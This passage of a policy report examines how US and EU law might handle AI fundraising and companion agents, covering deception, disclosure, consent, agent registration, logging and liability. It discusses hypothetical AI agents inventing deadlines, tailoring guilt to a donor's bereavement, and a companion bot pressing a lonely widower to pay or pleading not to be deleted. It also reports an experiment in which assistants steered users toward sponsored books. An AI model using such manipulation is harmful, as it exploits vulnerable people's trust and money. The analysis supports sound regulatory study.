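An AI agent could invent a deadline without anyone asking it to. Whether anyone asked for it matters less under the FTC's test than in a fraud case, because the FTC considers whether the message was likely to mislead, regardless of whether anyone knew it was false.

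### Guilt fitted to a donor's profile

Suppose instead that the nurse once mentioned in a reply that her mother had died in the university's hospital. Months later, Ella writes to her that student nurses there are still training without the equipment that patients like her mother need, and that most of her classmates have already given. Everything in the message is true, but Ella chose the wording because of the mother's death.

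The text contains no false statement, so the FTC's deception test is of little use. The unfairness test requires an injury beyond distress, and the nurse could avoid losing $100 by ignoring the text. The dance studio also used personal facts to press people into buying, but its students spent thousands of dollars. In a related dance studio case that the FTC cites, teams of salesmen refused to let a customer leave the room without signing.

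Article 5 of the AI Act is unlikely to help either, because a recent bereavement is not obviously a "social or economic situation" and a gift of €100 is rarely a significant harm. The EU directive comes closer, because under it one sign of an aggressive practice is exploiting a misfortune serious enough to impair someone's judgement. That could cover a company selling memorial plaques to the newly bereaved, but probably not a request for a gift. British fundraising guidance, however, does protect donors in vulnerable circumstances.

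The Digital Fairness Act would recognise that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from age or disability (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). It would also ban advertising based on profiles that use sensitive data such as health, religion or political views. Two of the four characteristics in Caffier and colleagues' profiles were politics and religiosity, so a business that tailored advertisements to similar profiles would probably break this rule. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposal leaves it out, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

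The nurse might also object that she thought everyone had received the same message. The *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) makes a similar complaint about prices, arguing that setting them from personal data runs against consumers' reasonable expectations in many markets. The comparison is limited because customers can compare two prices, whereas a donor has no standard appeal to compare with hers. Many donors also like a charity to remember who they are.

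### Affection, then a request to pay

A companion bot can create the feelings it later uses to ask for money. Suppose an 80-year-old widower has talked to one every evening for four months. When his free messages run out, it writes that it will miss him and that they can keep talking for $20 a month.

Charging for a service that someone enjoys is not manipulation, and the widower may consider the $20 well spent. Whether he was manipulated largely depends on what the company told him. The FTC has treated misrepresenting the purpose of a first contact as deceptive, so a company that advertised a free friend while designing the bot to turn lonely people into subscribers would be vulnerable to a deception claim. A company would also be vulnerable if its bot falsely threatened that his conversations would disappear.

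"I'll miss you" is harder to judge. The company could argue that nobody takes it literally, but the FTC would ask how a reasonable member of the targeted group would understand it. A lonely person who has talked to the bot for months may well believe it, even if he knows it is an AI.

An unfairness claim would resemble the dance studio case, in which fake social clubs helped sell lessons. A federal appeals court later included tactics for enticing elderly women into dance lesson contracts in a list of unfair practices, according to vLex's *Holland Furnace Company v. FTC*. The widower would pay only $240 a year, but the same design used on 100,000 people would bring in $24 million. The company's best defence is that he can cancel at any time. The FTC would have to show that his attachment makes cancelling unrealistic, and it has limited unfairness claims over undue influence to serious cases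 that resemble coercion.

Article 5 of the AI Act might apply because of his age, if the payments and his dependence on the bot together amounted to significant harm. But Roeingh (2026) observes in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that legislators did not write it with such relationships in mind. The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would require providers to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". It covers companions and general chatbots that minors can use, so it might not help an 80-year-old man.

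The EU directive's blacklist bars a trader from telling consumers that its job or livelihood will be in jeopardy unless they buy. A bot that begs users to subscribe so that it won't be deleted makes much the same plea, but software has no job or livelihood, so a regulator would probably have to rely on the directive's general ban on undue influence instead.

### Whether the rule is too vague to enforce

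Opponents of a general rule against manipulation can point out that fundraisers are supposed to make people feel something. The same photograph of a sick child informs one donor, moves another and distresses a third who has lost a child. A charity can't know in advance how much emotion a regulator will allow. Careful charities would therefore send duller appeals, and the worst offenders would not change theirs.

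It is also hard to prove that manipulation changed a particular person's choice. In the bookshop experiment, 26.8% of readers picked a sponsored book when the assistant merely listed it first. So of every 61 people who picked one after persuasion, about 27 would probably have done so anyway, and nobody can tell which ones.

The FTC's history supports the objection. In the 1970s the commission used its power over unfair practices to act against whatever it saw as violations of public policy, which caused "consternation in Congress", according to a later FTC speech. It adopted a narrower test in 1980, partly in response. Even in the letter setting out that test, the commission conceded that "undue influence" is difficult to define. After *Riley*, American courts would be especially suspicious of a vague rule about charity appeals.

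Supporters can reply that legislators could ban specific tactics, as the EU directive's blacklist does, instead of leaving the whole question to a regulator's judgement. A leaked draft of the Digital Fairness Act would have blacklisted ten manipulative designs, according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026). The published proposal would let the Commission add designs to the list later. The campaign group EDRi wants to go further in *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), which proposes treating addictive design as unfair by default if it relies on emotional profiling, so a company would have to justify using it.

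A proposal from the DSA Observatory (2026) would instead make exploiting people's "digital vulnerability" a breach of a trader's professional duties. This could cover tactics nobody has thought of yet, but it would do little to answer the complaint about vagueness. A blacklist gives companies clearer warning but is always somewhat out of date.

Manipulation is also easier to prove with AI agents than with human sales staff. In the bookshop experiment, assistants without instructions to persuade described sponsored and ordinary books in almost identical language. When given those instructions, they wrote far more about the sponsored books and talked down the rest. A regulator could run a company's agent with and without its commercial instructions on a thousand test customers and compare the results, without having to find out which customers the agent had steered. An instruction to conceal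 the agent's aim would be even easier to judge, if the regulator could obtain it.

This reply works well against hidden sponsors, false deadlines and orders to conceal. It works less well if the operator tells the agent only to raise as much money as possible and the agent learns on its own that guilt works. A regulator could still test whether the agent writes differently to bereaved donors, but it would have to decide which differences are considerate and which are exploitative. In the United States, a ban on accurate appeals that play on grief would probably fail because it would leave that decision to the regulator.

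## Options for new rules compared

Legislators may never agree on how much emotion an appeal can contain. It is easier to check whether an agent identified itself, whether the person had agreed to hear from it, and who must pay if it misled them. Advocates of new rules disagree about where to start, and the current US administration would mostly keep the law as it is.

Suppose Ella texts the nurse, chats about the training ward, promises that the whole gift will go there and sends a payment link. The nurse pays $100 without noticing that the box for a monthly gift is already ticked. By the time she checks her card statement, she has paid $300, and the university has spent it on general running costs.

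### Relying on existing law

The Trump administration holds that companies already answer for what their tools do. At an event in September 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson objected to language that makes AI agents sound like people, because companies can hide behind it. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, reports him as saying that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate". The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) quotes the FTC's head of consumer protection as saying that the agency has "no appetite for anything AI-related" in new rulemaking.

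The soundboard dispute supports this position, because it shows that a general ban on deception doesn't need rewriting whenever the technology changes. The industry and the FTC argued for a decade over whether a clip was "prerecorded", but the ban on lying to donors applied to ACS throughout.

The main difficulty is intent. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, warned in Stanciuc's article that existing law might leave nobody liable if an agent did something a person could be prosecuted for. The article was mostly about hacking, but *Madigan* creates a similar problem for fundraising fraud, because perhaps nobody knew that Ella's promise was false.

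The FTC's deception test doesn't require intent, as Ferguson's supporters can point out, but the FTC usually can't pursue a university. In most states, existing law also does little about an agent that asks for a gift without ever saying it is an AI.

### Disclosing identity and purpose

Supporters of a double disclosure can argue that neither half is enough alone. The nurse wouldn't learn from "I am an AI" that Ella's operator wants a monthly gift, or from a statement of purpose that software is making the request. In the British experiment with policy chatbots, an AI label made no meaningful difference to the bot's influence, but also disclosing its goal and instructions halved that influence.

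No current bill seems to require both disclosures when software asks people for money, but legislators have proposed parts of the idea. California's failed AB 410 covered identity. In August 2026 Representative Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require chatbots and AI search engines to disclose when paid arrangements influence their answers, according to his office's *Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (2026). The bill would cover a real version of the bookshop assistant, but probably not Ella, who openly promotes the university she represents.

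MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* (2026) describes the closest match, a federal bill that would protect websites by making AI web crawlers disclose their identity and purpose to the sites they visit. If it passed, website owners would have a right to know more about the software that visits their sites than the nurse has about the software that texts her.

The FTC might also be able to act against hidden purposes without a new statute. In 2026 it proposed a policy statement that focuses on AI systems designed to pursue undisclosed objectives that users would not reasonably expect, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. The proposal was largely a response to state laws that affect what AI models say, so whether the FTC would apply it to a fundraiser is speculative.

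Opponents can say that a purpose label is redundant in an open request for money, and that requiring charities to use a label worded as a warning would probably be unconstitutional. Neutral wording answers much of these objections. Ella could begin, "I'm Ella, an AI that the university uses to keep in touch with alumni and ask for gifts." That fits in an ordinary text message and resembles what hired callers already have to say. The experiment tested a much blunter notice, so a polite sentence like this would probably protect people less, though it would be easier to defend in court.

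### Requiring consent on every medium

A consent rule would limit the number of appeals, which disclosure can't do. If 50 charities have the nurse's number, an opt-out system could require her to send 50 requests to stop. The university now needs her consent to phone her in Ella's voice but not to text her the same words, and the rule would also end that inconsistency.

Fundraisers themselves worry about the volume of appeals. In an essay for The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025), Allison Fine predicts that AI may "supersize" the sector's addiction to constant appeals. She notes that fewer than 1% of people respond to charities' emails and that only 19% of first-time donors give again. *The Ethics of Using AI in Fundraising*, published by Hilborn Charity eNews, also warns that AI could worsen over-solicitation and intrusive tactics.

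But neither of them proposes a consent rule, and no one in Congress seems to be sponsoring one. The closest existing model is Britain's consent rule for marketing emails and texts. The FCC's stalled proposal on AI consent forms would not have covered Ella's texts.

The obvious objection to requiring consent is that a charity has to contact people to get it. If it emailed 1,000 lapsed donors and fewer than 1% responded, it would have permission to write to fewer than ten. The rule would also stop an AI agent from sending a text that a staff member could send freely, and a court would want to know why the two should be treated differently.

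Supporters could soften the rule by treating a recent gift as consent for a limited period. The telemarketing rule's exception for recorded appeals does this for two years. The nurse gave three years ago, so Ella would have needed to ask a human colleague to write first. This compromise helps established charities but not new ones, which have no recent donors.

### Registering agents and the people responsible

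Under a registration rule, each agent that asks people for money would have a registry entry naming a person or organisation responsible for it. This option appeals to people who think the main problem is finding someone to hold responsible, since an operator can rename its agent in minutes.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises several proposals from legal scholars for registering AI agents. Werbach proposes tiers of registration modelled on corporate law. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration would also record its function, the party responsible for it, the data it may use and its degree of autonomy. In return, the people deploying it would receive some legal protection as an incentive to register.

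The most developed federal proposal is the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026. It covers agents that shop or manage accounts for consumers, so it would not apply to Ella. It would apply to an agent that the nurse used to deal with appeals on large online platforms. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), the June discussion draft, the company providing such an agent would have to:

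- register with the FTC before the agent could use a large platform's special access route
- take reasonable measures to make sure that the agent follows its user's directions and avoids foreseeable harm
- keep real-time records and show them to the user on request.

The FTC could remove a provider from the register, and platforms could turn away agents from unregistered providers. Users could not waive these protections. However, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorisation.

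Charity regulators already use registration to keep out solicitors with a bad record. According to NASCO's *Annual Report 2024* (2024), Colorado refused in 2019 to register the fundraising company InfoCision, which had disclosed that its settlement with the FTC included a court order against misleading statements. InfoCision sued over the state's registration requirements. An AI vendor that a state turned away would probably sue too.

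Critics can reasonably say that dishonest operators won't register. State officials acknowledge that applying their rules to every online appeal is "virtually impossible", according to Engage for Good, which advises on charity partnerships. The best reply is that other companies could check the register, as platforms would under Warner's bill. Mobile carriers could refuse bulk texts from unregistered agents, and payment companies could refuse to process donations to them. These checks would stop many operators, but not one who used ordinary email and a cryptocurrency wallet. They would also need a quick way to correct mistakes, which California's "good standing" rule lacked.

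### How identifiers and logs would work

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares agent identifiers to the tail numbers on aircraft, and suggests adding them to existing duties to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. For a fundraising agent, the process could be fairly simple:

1. The operator registers Ella, names a responsible person and receives an identifier.
2. Ella's first text includes the identifier as a link to a public entry.
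3. The system gives the nurse's conversation its own number and stores every message.
4. If the nurse complains, the regulator uses the link to find the operator and the number to request the record.

The conversation number matters because hundreds of copies of Ella may be writing to donors at once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a separate identifier for each copy of an agent, and logs that include intermediate outputs and context as well as actions. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) would link each identifier to the model version and settings in use.

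A transcript would prove that Ella made the promise about the ward. A fuller log could show which newsletter she took it from and whether the university had already received complaints about it. Those complaints would help a state prove knowledge under *Madigan*, so some operators would rather not keep them, and a voluntary system would lose the most useful records. Ferguson said at the September event that "audit trails tell the real story", so he seems to want such evidence even without new rules.

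The public entry should name the operator. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a scheme that confirms a real legal person is behind an agent without revealing who it is. Its example is a laptop retailer's sales adviser. This may protect privacy in other settings, but a donor needs to know who is asking for her money. *Who Governs the Machine?* also calls for a human owner who bears "genuine accountability", a standard that a supervisor who can't stop the agent would not meet.

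The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cautions that agent identifiers and logs are at an early stage, with open questions about cost, tampering and whether they work with existing systems. These are serious problems for agents that operate across the internet and create other agents. Including a registration number in a text message and storing the conversation is much simpler. National Law Review notes that NIST, the US standards agency, has started a programme on AI agents, which might eventually produce a common format.

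Privacy is the harder problem for fundraising. Ella's logs might mention the death of the nurse's mother, and a university could search them for details to use in its next appeal. A logging rule would need to ban that use and limit who can read the logs.

### Who should pay

Under current law an AI "holds no rights, bears no duties" (*Operational Agency*, 2026), so the nurse could not recover anything from Ella. The possible defendants are the charity, the operator, the vendor and the developer of the underlying model. The university and the vendor might both be operators, because the university sets Ella's goal and the vendor runs the software.

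One option is to apply agency law, under which a person who authorises another to act for them, called the principal, is generally responsible for what the other does within that authority. Applying this to software requires deciding who the principal is. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports the scholar Lior's view that there can be several, including the developer and the business that deploys the agent. Lior favours strict liability, under which these principals would pay without proof of fault, and accepts that they could be jointly liable.

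Other scholars worry that the analogy could help companies avoid responsibility. A business is usually less liable for an independent contractor than for an employee, because it has less control over the contractor's work. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) discusses the danger of operators escaping liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate". *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) warns that the more independence the law attributes to software, the more companies will try to limit their liability for it. A legislature could avoid this by basing liability on an operator's power to control an agent, whether or not the operator used that power.

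American electronic-transaction law already treats software as a tool. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, according to the law firm Proskauer. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) explains that under the Act, software can form a contract for its user without being a legal agent. A person can also reverse some mistaken transactions if the software gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. The nurse might therefore be able to cancel the monthly charge if the payment page had no confirmation step. But the Act covers only business, commercial and governmental dealings, and a court might decide that a gift is none of these.

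California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, also bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame another party. The university therefore could not defend itself by saying that Ella acted autonomously, but it could still blame the vendor.

A sensible division would follow what each party controls:

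| Party | What it controls | What it could owe in the nurse's case |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | The money and the facts about its programmes | A refund, whoever was at fault |
| Operator | Ella's goal and the power to stop her | Penalties for misleading messages, including ones nobody read in advance |
| Vendor | The product's design and safeguards | A share of losses caused by faults such as the ticked box |
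| Model developer | The general-purpose model | Usually nothing, unless a defect in the model caused the loss |

The nurse should not have to work out these shares herself. If the parties were jointly liable, she could claim the full $300 from the university, which could then recover $120 from the vendor if the vendor was 40% to blame. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to cover liability, logging and incident reports in their contracts with suppliers of agents. Such terms would settle many of these disputes in advance.

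Much of the debate in Congress is about the model developer's liability. Stanciuc reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems and let private parties sue developers, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy covers both operators and developers, but *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes it as concerning hacking incidents.

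Rossini argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) that the gaps in liability are especially large for model developers. These gaps seem less important in fundraising, because a developer can't know whether a university will spend a gift on a ward, and the university and vendor are usually easy to find. Developer liability would matter more if an anonymous operator disappeared with the money, or if a model kept claiming to be human despite clear instructions not to.

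Even a clear right to sue is of little use to a donor who has lost $300. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary lawsuits with two alternatives. One gives companies immunity in return for measures such as outside audits, and the other compensates victims without deciding who was at fault. A small no-fault refund fund, paid for by registration fees, would suit donors better than lawsuits. Immunity would be risky because a vendor could pass its audit and still run an agent that misleads people.

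### One monthly gift under each option

| Step | Existing law | Identity and purpose disclosure | Consent on every medium | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text | Ella can usually text the nurse without asking, and in most states need not mention AI | Ella says that she is an AI and that she raises money for the university | Ella can't text unless the nurse has agreed to AI appeals | The text links to an entry naming the operator |
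| Request | The promise about the ward must be true | Ella also says that she is seeking a monthly gift | No change | A named party answers for the promise |
| Payment | Deception law may cover the ticked box | The page repeats that the gift is monthly | No change, because consent to contact is not consent to payment | The payment company checks Ella's registration |
| Record | Mostly whatever the operator chooses to keep | Proof that the disclosure appeared | Dated proof of consent | The conversation, instructions and source material |

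Only the consent rule would have prevented the text. Disclosure of the monthly goal might have saved the nurse $200, if she had read it. Registration would not have changed her decision, but it would have made a refund easier to get.

None of the options would reliably deal with the pre-ticked box, which caused two-thirds of her loss. A rule that donors must tick the box themselves for every monthly gift, with the amount and frequency shown beside it, would address the problem directly. It would help just as much when a human fundraiser sent the link.

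### Costs to small charities

Disclosure costs almost nothing to provide, although charities may lose some gifts because of it. Requiring consent would probably hurt a small charity more than any other option, because it could no longer contact most of the people it wants to reach.

The cost of registration depends on who has to register. Charities that register in several states already face different exemptions and renewal dates, according to Wiss' *Charitable Solicitation Registration* (2026). Suppose 40 states each charged AI operators $200 a year, the fee Alaska charged paid solicitors in 2019. A vendor with 200 clients would pay $8,000, or $40 per client. A food bank that built its own agent and solicited in all 40 states would pay the whole $8,000 itself, before staff time. A single national register would be much fairer to the food bank.

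Any exemption for small charities should depend on how many people the operator contacts for all its clients combined. An exemption based on each charity's size would have covered many of ACS's clients, even though ACS made more than a billion calls. Counting the operator's total contacts would exempt the food bank but still cover a company like ACS.

### Donations and sales

There are good reasons to treat gifts and purchases differently. Charity appeals have stronger constitutional protection, and donors have more trouble finding out what their money bought. Shoppers risk relying on an adviser that seems neutral but works for one of the sellers. A purpose disclosure is therefore most useful in sales, while donors would learn more from a statement of who gets paid and whether the charity has promised to spend the gift in a particular way.

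Registration also suits donations better than sales. Most states already have an office that registers charities and their paid solicitors. A register of every shop with an AI sales agent would be enormous and would add little to existing business registries.

Identity disclosure is a better candidate for a common rule. Ella could sell the nurse a dinner ticket and ask for a gift in the same conversation, and it would be strange if she had to disclose that she is an AI for only one of those requests. A common rule would still need enforcers with power over both sales and donations. A federal bill could easily leave this out. Warner's draft has a clause headed "Nonprofit organizations and common carriers", but its text extends the FTC's power only to common carriers, such as phone companies.
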